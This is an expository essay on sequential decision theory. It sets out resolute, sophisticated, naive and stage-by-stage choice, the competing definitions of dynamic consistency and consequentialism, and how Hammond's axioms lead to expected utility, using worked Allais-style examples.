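# Resolute choice and consequentialist dynamic consistency in sequential decisions

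## Decision trees, plans and the preferences that cause the conflict

Dynamic choice theory is the part of decision theory that deals with choices an agent makes one after another, often with some uncertainty resolving in between. Textbook decision theory usually starts from a single act, in which the agent surveys her options, takes one and waits for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a case where every choice in a series looks right on its own terms but the series as a whole serves the agent's concerns badly.

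Resolute choice is one proposed solution. A resolute person adopts a plan at the outset and carries it out, even at a point where she would choose otherwise had she never adopted it. Whether she ever needs to do this depends on her preferences. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent who judges her choices by their consequences, and does so consistently in every sequence of choices she could face, has to maximize expected utility, the standard measure of the worth of a risky option. Such an agent never wants to abandon a good plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina replied that someone who rejects one of Hammond's premises can have other preferences about risk and still stick to her plans. These other preferences are common, and each looks sensible.

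### Trees, plans and prospects

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision problem with several steps. At a choice node, usually drawn as a square, the agent picks a branch. At a chance node, usually drawn as a circle, an event outside her control determines the branch, and she knows the probability of each. Every path ends in a final outcome. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a final outcome to describe the world in enough detail to include everything that matters to the agent.

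In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. We can add a later choice to her example, between repairing the boat and going home if a storm damages it. The tree then has a choice node at the start, a chance node after "boat", and another choice node after the damage.

A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice node she could reach while following it. The boat problem has three plans: stay in town; take the boat and repair any damage; and take the boat and give up if there is damage. "Stay in town" is complete without an instruction about repairs, because an agent who stays in town never has to decide about them.

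Once the agent settles on a plan, only chance determines the final outcome, so each plan gives every possible outcome a probability. This probability distribution is called a prospect. Trees with quite different shapes can offer the same prospects, and the formal conditions on sequential choice concern whether the shape should matter to a rational agent.

A prospect can have other prospects as its prizes. XpY is the prospect that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. If X is also a prospect, the probabilities multiply, so a two-in-three chance of a one-in-two chance of a prize is a one-in-three chance of that prize.

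### Expected utility and its four axioms

Suppose a function u assigns a number, a utility, to each final outcome. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that X gives to the outcome:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o of X.

An agent conforms to expected utility theory if there is some utility function u such that she finds X at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). In Thoma's version of the boat problem, without the added choice, a year on a sound boat has utility 200, a year on a damaged one 20, and a year in town 100. If the boat has a 50% chance of being sound, taking it has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. This is more than the 100 from staying in town, so the person should sail.

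Many decision theorists regard these numbers as only a convenient record of preferences. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 makes that view possible: if an agent's preferences over prospects obey certain axioms, a suitable u exists. Gustafsson uses a standard set of four axioms for prospects with finitely many outcomes. Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y that she strictly prefers X.

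- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, for any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. Roughly, nothing is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.

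The disputed condition is independence, which requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. In Thoma's example, a person would rather play a game for a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer than for a 20% chance of a pint. If it becomes doubtful whether there will be a game tonight, she should still prefer to play for the pitcher. She gets the same either way if the game is cancelled, so only the case in which she plays can favour one option, and in that case she already prefers to play for the pitcher.

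The axiom comes in several strengths. Gustafsson notes that the usual derivation of expected utility needs only that X ≻ Y implies XpZ ≻ YpZ. He also identifies a much weaker version: if X ≻ Y, then it is not the case that YpZ ≻ XpZ. This version prohibits only outright reversals, and it is too weak to give expected utility even with the other three axioms. The preferences at issue here violate even this version.

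### The Allais lotteries and a simpler pair

The best-known challenge to Independence goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In the modern version, a draw from 100 tickets decides what the agent wins:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and also prefer L4 to L3. Because L1 and L2 have the same outcomes on tickets 1–89, as do L3 and L4, those outcomes cannot be a reason for either preference. On the remaining eleven tickets, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4. Independence therefore implies that anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4.

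The Allais preferences are still easy to understand. L1 guarantees a million dollars, whereas L3 leaves the agent with an 89% chance of nothing anyway, so she may as well try for the larger prize. Certainty is a feature of a whole row of the table, so adding up the value of each ticket separately leaves it out.

A defender of expected utility might answer that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Thoma discusses a case of Machina's in which this answer works. Of 100 tickets, 99 win a trip to Venice, and the last one gives either a film about Venice or a dull evening at home. Someone who normally likes such films may choose the dull evening, since the film would remind her of the trip she missed. Her choice no longer violates Independence once "film, with disappointment" counts as a different outcome from "film". Thoma thinks the same move arguably fails for the Allais lotteries,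 and cites a long argument by Michael Weber that it does. In what follows, $0 counts as the same outcome however the agent gets it.

A smaller example has the same structure and is easier to calculate with. Gustafsson simplified it from one that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979. Let A be $1M for sure, B a one-in-two chance of $3M and otherwise nothing, and C nothing. Let p be 2/3. Then ApC is a two-in-three chance of $1M, and BpC is a one-in-three chance of $3M. The agent prefers A to B, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She prefers BpC to ApC, because she runs that risk with both and $3M is the better prize. So A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC, which is exactly the reversal that the weakest version of Independence prohibits. (The Allais preferences alone do not go quite so far. They violate the "if and only if" axiom, but they conflict with the weakest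 version only if the agent also has a preference between the two gambles that make up tickets 90–100.)

No assignment of utilities makes this agent's preferences consistent with expected utility theory. We can set u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1, since this only fixes the scale, and write x for u($3M). Preferring A to B then requires 1 > x/2, so x < 2, but preferring BpC to ApC requires x/3 > 2/3, so x > 2.

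### A rule that yields these preferences

One might suspect that such an agent is simply muddled. But a definite rule can produce her preferences, and one of the simplest comes from the economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, trace its motivation to the Allais paradox and explain how it works. The agent measures each outcome against the value of the prospect as a whole. Outcomes above that value elate her and outcomes below it disappoint her, and a number β governs how much more the disappointments count. For a prospect with two outcomes the theory becomes very simple. If q is the chance of the better outcome, then, as Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method*, show, that outcome gets the weight q/(1 + (1 − q)β).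 With β = 0 the weight is just q, and the agent maximizes expected utility. With β = 1 it is

r(q) = q/(2 − q),

and a two-outcome prospect is worth u(low) + r(q) · (u(high) − u(low)).

Now let u be 0 for $0, 1 for $1M and 2.75 for $3M. The four prospects come out as follows.

| Prospect | Better outcome | Chance q | Weight r(q) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | $3M | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.917 |
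| ApC | $1M | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| BpC | $3M | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.55 |

The value of B is 0.917. Winning would put the agent 1.833 above that value, and losing would put her 0.917 below it. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so expected elation is twice expected disappointment. Bellini and colleagues prove that in this theory the value of a prospect is always the point at which expected elation is 1 + β times expected disappointment, and here 1 + β is 2.

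The weights also explain why her preference flips. Between A and B, the weight falls from 1 to 1/3, so she would choose B only if $3M were worth more than 3 times as much to her as $1M. Between ApC and BpC, it falls from 1/2 to 1/5, so $3M need only be worth more than 2.5 times as much. Her figure of 2.75 lies between these thresholds, so she prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. For an expected-utility maximizer both thresholds are 2, so this reversal cannot occur. The reversal doesn't require β to be exactly 1. In general the thresholds are 2 + β and (6 + 4β)/(3 + β), and the first exceeds the second by β(1 + β)/(3 + β), so for any positive β there are some relative values of $3M and $1M that produce the reversal.

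Her preferences violate Independence, but they satisfy Completeness and Transitivity because the rule gives each prospect a single number. They also satisfy Continuity for these prospects because r rises continuously from 0 to 1.

Gul's rule is too simple to describe how people actually choose. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt measured β for monetary gains, monetary losses and years of life, and found that it rises with the probability of the better outcome, whereas Gul's theory requires it to be constant. This matters little for the example, which needs only a coherent agent with these preferences, and other theories also allow such an agent. For two-outcome prospects, Gul's rule is a special case of rank-dependent utility, a family of theories in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory with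 a similar weighting function as an account of rational preference.

### The same preferences in a tree

So far the agent has only compared prospects side by side. Now put them into a tree that begins with a chance node. With probability 1/3 she gets C, which is nothing, and the problem is over. With probability 2/3 she comes to a choice node, where she can have A or B. If she takes A, she receives $1M. If she takes B, a fair coin decides between $3M and nothing. (Gustafsson's argument for Independence uses this tree with one addition, a chance to pay a small fee at the start.)

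She knows the whole tree in advance. It has only one choice node, so she has two possible plans. She can plan to take A if she reaches that node, or plan to take B. The plan to take A has the prospect ApC, worth 0.50 to her. The plan to take B has the prospect BpC, worth 0.55, so it is the better plan before anything has happened.

Suppose she is lucky and reaches the choice node. C is no longer possible. She can have a million dollars for certain, worth 1, or a coin toss for three million, worth 0.917. She prefers the million, but she had planned to take the coin toss.

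The agent's tastes stay the same throughout the tree, and only the prospects she is choosing between change. She prefers A to B both before and after the chance event, she never ranks ApC above BpC, and she learns nothing she had not allowed for. Her case differs from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes a person who means to save for retirement but, whenever the moment to save comes, prefers to spend the money on some small indulgence. That person's ranking of the same two options reverses as one of them draws near.

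The two points of view differ because of how r weights chances. At the start, $3M has a one-in-three chance, so its weight is r(1/3) = 1/5. If she instead weighted the two chance events one at a time, the weight would be r(2/3) × r(1/2) = 1/6, and the plan to take B would be worth 0.458, less than the plan to take A. An expected-utility maximizer gets a weight of 1/3 either way, which is why she never wants to depart from her own plan.

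The order of events matters too. If the agent had to choose between ApC and BpC before any chance event, with no further choice to make, she would take BpC. The tree offers her the same two prospects and differs only in letting her choose after the first chance event. The same conflict can arise for any agent who prefers X to Y but prefers YpZ to XpZ, in a tree where chance leads with probability p to a choice between X and Y, and otherwise to Z. In 1989 Machina built a similar tree from the original Allais lotteries, in which the agent learns whether the winning ticket is among the first 89 before she chooses.

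At the choice node, the agent can take a sure million. Her best plan, which she made knowing she might reach this node, was to turn it down. Should she still follow that plan?

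## What dynamic consistency and consequentialism each require

Theorists have used "dynamic consistency" for two kinds of consistency. An agent has the first if she does what she planned to do, which here means taking the coin toss. She has the second if she makes the choice she would make if the rest of the tree had never existed, which here means taking the million. Theorists have also used "consequentialism" for at least two requirements, and a resolute agent meets one of them and violates the other.

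McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes four conditions that discussions of dynamic consistency and consequentialism tend to conflate. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* states them formally. All four concern which plans are "acceptable" to the agent, by whatever standard she uses to choose among them.

### McClennen's four conditions

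- Simple reduction: if the agent makes only one choice, at the very start, a plan is acceptable if and only if its prospect is.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: a plan is acceptable in a tree if and only if it would be acceptable in a version of the tree where she picks a whole plan at the start and a mechanism carries it out.
- Dynamic consistency: at any choice node that an acceptable plan can reach, a way of continuing is acceptable if and only if it continues a plan that was acceptable at the start.
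- Separability: at any choice node, a way of continuing is acceptable if and only if it would be acceptable in a separate tree that began at that node.

In the running example, the agent gets nothing with probability 1/3, and otherwise she chooses between A, a sure million, and B, a coin toss for three million. We can ask her five questions. Does she prefer the prospect ApC or BpC? Which plan would she pick if she had to fix it at the start? Which plan does she adopt if she will have to make the later choice herself? Which option does she choose when she reaches the node? Which would she choose if the problem had started there? Each of McClennen's conditions requires the answers to two consecutive questions to agree.

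She prefers BpC to ApC, so her first answer is B. She would take A in a problem that started at the node, so her last answer is A. Her answer therefore has to switch from B to A somewhere in between. The table shows four agents with these preferences who switch at different points.

| Agent | Preferred prospect | Plan if fixed at the start | Plan adopted in the tree | Choice at the node | Choice if the tree began there | Condition broken |
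|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-by-stage | B | A | A | A | A | Simple reduction |
| Sophisticated | B | B | A | A | A | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence |
| Naive | B | B | B | A | A | Dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | B | B | B | B | A | Separability |

The stage-by-stage agent applies her weights to one chance event at a time, so, as we saw, she values the plan to take B less than the plan to take A. But she prefers a single draw with a one-in-three chance of $3M to one with a two-in-three chance of $1M. She cares whether the uncertainty resolves in one step or two, even when the overall probabilities are the same. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, credits this approach to the economist Uzi Segal. She finds it original and notes that real people often violate reduction, but she sets it aside because it complicates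 probability calculations in trees.

The sophisticated agent predicts that she will take A at the node, so she drops the plan to take B, which she would not carry out. If she could leave binding instructions with a lawyer, she would tell him to take B. If she is criticized for choosing differently with the lawyer and without him, she could answer that he gives her an option she otherwise lacks. Etchart-Vincent similarly points out that devices for binding oneself, strictly speaking, change the decision tree.

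The naive agent adopts the plan to take B and abandons it at the node. (McClennen calls her "myopic", a word other authors reserve for someone who ignores later choices.) The resolute agent adopts the same plan and carries it out, although she would take A if she were offered A or B without having made a plan.

McClennen tests the last three of these agents on a decision tree with the same conflict, built from a choice between a sure $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. The table gives his diagnosis of each agent.

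McClennen's dynamic consistency applies only to nodes that an acceptable plan can reach, so it gives no guidance to an agent who has strayed from all her acceptable plans by mistake. Separability also applies to nodes that no acceptable plan can reach. Simple reduction and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence are together equivalent to what McClennen calls plan reduction, the condition that a plan is acceptable if and only if its prospect is acceptable, however many choices it takes to carry out the plan. Both the naive agent and the resolute agent accept plan reduction at the start of the tree.

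### The same words for different conditions

Hammond states three axioms in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*. The first requires the agent's behaviour to be well defined in every finite decision tree except those in which some chance event has probability zero. The second, which he describes as dynamic consistency, requires her behaviour at a choice node to be the same in the full tree as in the subtree that starts there. This is very close to McClennen's separability and does not depend on whether she made a plan. Of the four agents in the table, only the resolute one violates it, and the naive agent satisfies it even though she abandons her plan.

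Hammond's third axiom, consequentialism, requires the consequences of an agent's behaviour to depend only on which consequences the decision tree makes attainable, so the agent's behaviour must lead to the same prospects in any two trees that offer the same prospects. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen (1990) quotes Hammond's gloss that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. McClennen takes this principle to include both simple reduction and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.

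The naive agent also violates consequentialism, because Hammond applies it to what the agent actually does. If she chooses once between ApC and BpC, she gets BpC, but in the tree, which offers the same two prospects, she ends up with ApC. The resolute agent gets BpC both times, so she is a consequentialist in Hammond's sense.

A resolute chooser isn't a consequentialist in Machina's sense. In 1989, he used "consequentialism" for the practice of evaluating the remaining part of a decision tree as if it were a new tree. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, observes that this seems equivalent to McClennen's separability. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a condition Decision-Tree Separability, but he states it as a condition on which options are rational at a node, rather than as a practice. So even if an agent regularly violates separability in her behaviour, whether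 she is irrational remains an open question.

The terms cause the most confusion over the sophisticated agent, whose behaviour is classified in three different ways. McClennen counts her as dynamically consistent, since she carries out the only plan she adopts. Etchart-Vincent counts her as dynamically inconsistent. Because a plan exists only in the agent's mind, Etchart-Vincent looks for a test that an observer could apply, and compares the agent's choices in the tree with her choices in a version where she must make every decision before any chance event. The sophisticated agent picks B in that version and A in the tree, so she fails. Lotito's review sorts the same agents by a shorter list of conditions (reduction, dynamic consistency and Machina's consequentialism), and classes the sophisticated agent as violating reduction.

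| Requirement | McClennen | Hammond | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a node, only the part of the tree still ahead matters | Separability | Dynamic consistency | Consequentialism (Machina, Etchart-Vincent); Decision-Tree Separability (Gustafsson) |
| The agent carries out the plan she judged best | Dynamic consistency | No separate name | |
| Her choices in the tree match the plan she would fix at the start | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence plus dynamic consistency | Part of consequentialism | Dynamic consistency (Etchart-Vincent) |
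| Trees with the same attainable consequences lead to the same consequences | Simple reduction plus both conditions in the row above | Consequentialism | |

Hammond later adopted a vocabulary closer to McClennen's. In their chapter *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, he and Horst Zank follow the economist Robin Cubitt in treating dynamic consistency, separability and reduction as distinct principles. They derive all three from one consequentialist hypothesis, applied to subtrees as well as whole trees.

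Machina also applies the term "separability" to preferences over prospects, where it is a component of Independence. Preferring A to B but BpC to ApC violates separability in this sense. All four agents in the table have these preferences, but only the resolute one also violates separability as a condition on choices in a tree.

### Why dynamic consistency does not by itself imply expected utility

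People who violate Independence are not always dynamically inconsistent, as the counterexamples in the table show, though it is often claimed that they are. A problem that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa devised in 1968, described in Lotito's review, makes it easy to see where that claim goes wrong. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you win some prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1M for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

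Raiffa asks whether your choice after a white ball would depend on what Q was. He also asks whether you would choose differently if you had to announce your choice before the draw instead of making it afterwards. Someone who answers no to both questions cannot have the Allais preferences.

But the two questions are independent. Suppose you announce the sure million and take it when Q is $1M, and announce the gamble and take it when Q is nothing. You have the Allais preferences, and you have never departed from an announcement. You answered no to the question about announcing early, which concerns dynamic consistency, but yes to the question about Q, which concerns separability, because you let a prize you can no longer win affect your choice.

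Etchart-Vincent states the correct version as a theorem. If an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and satisfies both reduction and consequentialism in Machina's sense, then she is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies Independence. An agent who gives up either reduction or Machina's consequentialism can violate Independence and still be dynamically consistent. The table includes two such agents: the stage-by-stage agent, who gives up reduction, and the resolute agent, who gives up Machina's consequentialism. On McClennen's weaker definition of dynamic consistency, the sophisticated agent also violates Independence and is still consistent.

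Hill (2020) uses an example in which some probabilities are unknown to argue that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better formulation removes its conflict with preferences that violate expected utility.

Sticking to one's plans is an attractive ideal, but it is not enough to justify expected utility. A defender of expected utility must also give a reason to ignore the branches that chance has closed off. The need for this further reason does not show that a resolute agent is rational.

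In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), the most recent statement of his view, Hammond requires that an agent's behaviour in every decision tree be explicable as avoiding consequences she could have foreseen she would regret. Regret here means recognizing a mistake, so losing a sensible bet doesn't count. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling. He then reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and realizes that he was about to make a mistake.

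The man finds his error by imagining that he already has the car and is deciding only about the radio. To apply the same test to our agent, we imagine that she has survived the first chance event and is choosing only between A and B. She would take A, so her plan to take B looks like an error. The resolute agent can agree that the man made an error and still reject the test in her own case. He bought the radio because the car's large price made the radio's small one hard to notice. She planned to take B because she risked winning nothing under either plan and so might as well try for the larger prize, and she may not consider that a lapse of attention.

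### What counts as a consequence

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Hammond's and Machina's conditions do not imply this view, because they place no limits on what the agent values, and a thoroughly selfish person can satisfy both. Nor does the view imply either condition. A philanthropist who judged acts only by their effects on human welfare could still rank risky projects by Gul's rule and so violate Independence.

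Hammond also lets a consequence include anything the agent cares about. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, gives an example in which what counts as a consequence determines whether the agent is a consequentialist. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, she may shout at you. Suppose you would slam the door if you thought she would have shouted, and leave calmly otherwise. If consequences include only what actually happens, your choice between the two ways of leaving depends on something that is not a consequence of either. It also violates Hammond's consistency condition, because it depends on a part of the tree you can no longer reach. If consequences also include what Barbara would have done, your choice is consequentialist.

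A resolute agent could argue the same way. If "a million, after giving up the plan" is a different outcome from "a million", then the choice at the node is not between A and B, and she can keep to her plan without violating separability. But if any feature of the past can make outcomes different, separability no longer rules anything out. This is one reason to count $0 as the same outcome however the agent arrives at it.

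Caring only about consequences can mean different things, even when the consequences are fixed. Perea distinguishes two versions of this idea for games in which several people move in turn. On the preference-based version, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on how probable each strategy makes each consequence, given her beliefs about the other players. The utility-based version also requires that she rank strategies by expected utility, for some utility function on consequences. The utility-based version implies the preference-based one. To show that the converse fails, Perea describes a game in which player 1 chooses among three strategies, player 2 chooses e or f, and player 3 chooses g or h. Each cell gives the outcome, with player 1's utility in brackets.

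| Player 1's strategy | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | z1 (−1) | z3 (0) | z1 (1) | z4 (0) |
| a, then d | z5 (0) | z2 (0) | z6 (0) | z2 (0) |
| b | z7 (0) | z7 (0) | z8 (0) | z8 (0) |

No single utility function on the outcomes fits player 1's preferences, because the columns imply different comparisons of z7 and z8. In the columns with f, z7 is as good as z2, and z2 is as good as z8, so z7 and z8 should be equally good. In the columns with e, z7 is better than z1 by 1, and z1 is better than z8 by 1, so z7 should be better than z8 by 2. The outcome z1 also has two different utilities, but that alone proves little, since we could add a constant to every number in a column without changing how player 1 ranks her strategies. Adding constants does not affect either comparison of z7 and z8.

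She still satisfies the preference-based version. For any two of her strategies, the outcome probabilities determine exactly what she believes about the other players. She therefore never faces the same pair of probability distributions under two different beliefs, so she can never rank such a pair in two different ways.

Perea proves that the two versions coincide in many ordinary cases, such as when every player observes all earlier moves. But Perea assumes that the player already ranks her strategies by the expected value of some utility function, even if that function depends on more than the outcomes. The agent with the million and the coin toss ranks plans purely by their prospects, which satisfies the preference-based version if we treat chance as the other player, but her ranking does not match the expected value of any utility function. To derive expected utility from her concern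 with consequences, Hammond also needs his consistency axiom.

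## How the conditions lead to expected utility

Hammond's 1988 theorem is about behaviour rules, which mark one or more moves as acceptable at every choice node of a decision tree. He assumes that the rule satisfies the three axioms from the previous section. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover every finite tree except those with zero-probability branches. His version of dynamic consistency, which we can call subtree consistency, requires the same behaviour in a subtree as in the full tree. Under his consequentialism, only the attainable prospects matter.

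It follows that the rule always leads to the best attainable prospects according to a single ranking, and that this ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Independence. If the rule is also continuous, the agent maximizes expected utility.

Hammond (1992) explains in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that decision theory usually assumes a preference ordering from the start, but many ethical theorists doubt that anyone should have one, so he wanted to derive the ordering from assumptions that people would find easier to accept. In *Rationality in Economics*, he also doubts that money pumps can justify an ordering, and turns to decision trees instead. He does not claim that consistency is enough for rationality, since an agent could consistently minimize what she ought to maximize.

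### What the agent can get and what she will get

Both halves of the proof compare the prospects a tree makes attainable with the prospects the rule leads to. We find the attainable prospects by working backwards from the ends of the tree. At an outcome, only that outcome is attainable. At a choice node, a prospect is attainable if it is still attainable after some move. At a chance node, the attainable prospects are all the mixtures we can make by picking one attainable prospect from each branch and weighting it by that branch's probability.

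We find the prospects the rule leads to by doing the same calculation but counting only the acceptable moves at each choice node. In the running example, the agent may reach a choice between the sure million (A) and the coin toss (B), so the attainable prospects are ApC and BpC. If only A is acceptable at that choice node, the rule leads to ApC.

Hammond's consequentialism implies that every finite set F of prospects has a set acc(F) of acceptable members, and that the rule leads to acc(F) in every tree where F is the attainable set. The set acc(F) is never empty because the rule always marks some move.

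### Deriving the ranking

Let G be a subset of F. We can offer the agent F in a one-step tree, where she picks any member immediately, or in a two-step tree, where she either takes a member of F outside G or moves to a node where she chooses from G.

The attainable set is F in both trees, so by Hammond's consequentialism both lead to acc(F). By subtree consistency, an agent who moves on in the two-step tree chooses from G just as she would if G were the whole problem, so she gets a member of acc(G). If moving on is acceptable, all of acc(G) is therefore in acc(F), and no other member of G is. If moving on is unacceptable, no member of G is in acc(F). Hence:

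if acc(F) contains any members of G, then those members are exactly acc(G).

This is a condition on choice functions that the economist Kenneth Arrow studied in 1959. It rules out cycles, for example. Suppose an agent accepts only X from {X, Y}, only Y from {Y, Z} and only Z from {X, Z}. She must accept something from {X, Y, Z}. If she accepts X, Arrow's condition requires her to accept X from {X, Z}, but she accepts only Z from that pair. The same problem arises if she accepts Y or Z.

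To rank all the options, let X ≿ Y mean that X is in acc({X, Y}). This relation is complete because acc({X, Y}) is never empty. To show that it is transitive, suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. If Z is in acc({X, Y, Z}), then by Arrow's condition the members of {Y, Z} that are in acc({X, Y, Z}) are exactly those in acc({Y, Z}), which includes Y, so Y is in acc({X, Y, Z}) too. By the same reasoning, if Y is in acc({X, Y, Z}), then so is X. At least one of the three is in acc({X, Y, Z}), so X must be. By Arrow's condition, X is then also in acc({X, Z}), so X ≿ Z.

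The ranking also determines choices from larger sets. If X is in acc(F), then it is acceptable when paired with any other member of F, so it is at least as good as all of them. Conversely, if X is at least as good as every member of F, then it is at least as good as some acceptable member, so X is also acceptable by Arrow's condition.

### Deriving Independence

The next comparison is between a tree with a chance event and a tree without one. In the first tree, chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. In the second, the agent chooses between ApC and BpC.

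By subtree consistency, the agent who reaches the choice node in the first tree takes a member of acc({A, B}). This tree therefore leads to ApC if and only if A ≿ B. The second tree leads to ApC if and only if ApC ≿ BpC. Both trees have the same attainable prospects, so Hammond's consequentialism requires them to lead to the same result:

A ≿ B if and only if ApC ≿ BpC.

Since A, B and C can be any prospects and p any positive probability, this is Independence in its full strength.

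This is why the agent has to break one of the two conditions. She breaks Hammond's consequentialism if she takes A at the node, and subtree consistency if she takes B.

The converse also holds. For any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence, we can define a rule that permits a move at a node exactly when one of the best prospects available at that node can still be reached afterward. Hammond shows in his prerationality paper that this rule satisfies all his conditions. Independence ensures that the best plan for the whole tree includes a best continuation on every branch, so an agent who chooses afresh at each node still follows a best plan. The three assumptions therefore imply nothing about preferences beyond the ranking and Independence.

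### From a ranking to utilities and probabilities

A ranking can satisfy Independence without being an expected-utility ranking. Hammond gives an example with three consequences. The agent always prefers the prospect with the higher chance of y1, and considers the chance of y2 only to break ties. She therefore prefers a one-in-a-million chance of y1, with y3 otherwise, to y2 for certain. If we set the utility of y1 to 1 and that of y3 to 0, the utility of y2 must be above 0, because she prefers y2 to y3, but smaller than every positive probability of y1. No real number satisfies both conditions.

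Hammond excludes such rankings with a continuity assumption about behaviour. It applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where these approach positive limits. If a move is acceptable in all of these trees, it must also be acceptable in the limiting tree. The agent who puts y1 first violates this assumption. Suppose she must choose between two lotteries. The first gives her y1 with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise y3, while the second gives her y1 with a probability of exactly one half and otherwise y2. She chooses the first however small its advantage in the probability of y1, but when that advantage disappears she accepts only the second. With continuity added, a 1953 theorem by Israel Herstein and John Milnor gives expected utility, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

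So far every chance event has had a known probability. Hammond's 1988 paper also covers trees with events of unknown probability, such as which horse wins a race. Replacing the chance node in the proof of Independence with such an event gives a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same results when an event does not occur, the agent must rank them as she would if she knew that the event had occurred.

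This excludes a common response to a problem posed by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. A yellow ball loses both of the first two bets and wins both of the second two, so under the principle, adding yellow to both bets shouldn't reverse the preference.

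Even with continuity, we cannot infer the agent's probabilities from these choices. Suppose a full water tank during a drought adds 6 to the value of a farmer's plan. She may give a drought probability 0.6 and the tank a utility of 10, or a drought probability 0.3 and the tank a utility of 20. To tell which is true, we need state independence, which requires her to rank consequences the same way in every state. If the same improvement in her circumstances then adds 6 in a drought and 4 in a wet year, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Hammond's proof also requires each state to offer at least three consequences that she ranks strictly.

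### Which trees the rule must cover

Hammond defends the unrestricted domain by arguing that a theory that excludes some trees could not handle every decision problem that might conceivably arise. The two derivations use only small trees, in which a choice follows either another choice or a chance event. Both kinds are common in ordinary life, so the derivations do not depend on whether an agent needs a policy for trees that nobody will ever face.

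However, the proofs must be able to put any consequence at the end of any branch, which causes trouble when a consequence includes part of the agent's history. Suppose she treats "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a separate consequence. The rule must then cover a tree where this is a prize in a simple lottery and nobody ever offers her a million. Hammond accepts purely hypothetical problems, but he requires the rule to cover only logically possible trees, and this one is impossible because she cannot turn down a million she was never offered.

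Hammond himself relies on rich consequences when he defends subtree consistency. He calls it "almost tautological", because once the agent reaches a node, only the rest of the tree remains, and an earlier recommendation has no force. He makes an exception for a resolution that she regards as ethically relevant, and says the consequences should then include whether she kept it. This would let a resolute agent satisfy subtree consistency, but "a million, after breaking a resolution" cannot be an outcome of a tree in which she made no resolution. The theorem applies and rules out her choice if consequences are simple enough to appear in any tree, but some of the trees that the proofs need may be impossible once consequences are rich enough to express her reasons.

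Hammond removes zero-probability branches from the tree because the conditions would otherwise require the agent to be indifferent between all prospects. Suppose chance leads with probability 0 to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. The prospect of the whole tree is C, whichever she would choose. If moves with the same consequences are equally acceptable, she must accept both A and B at that node. Subtree consistency then requires her to accept both when they are the only options in a tree of their own. Since A and B could be any two prospects, the same argument applies to every pair.

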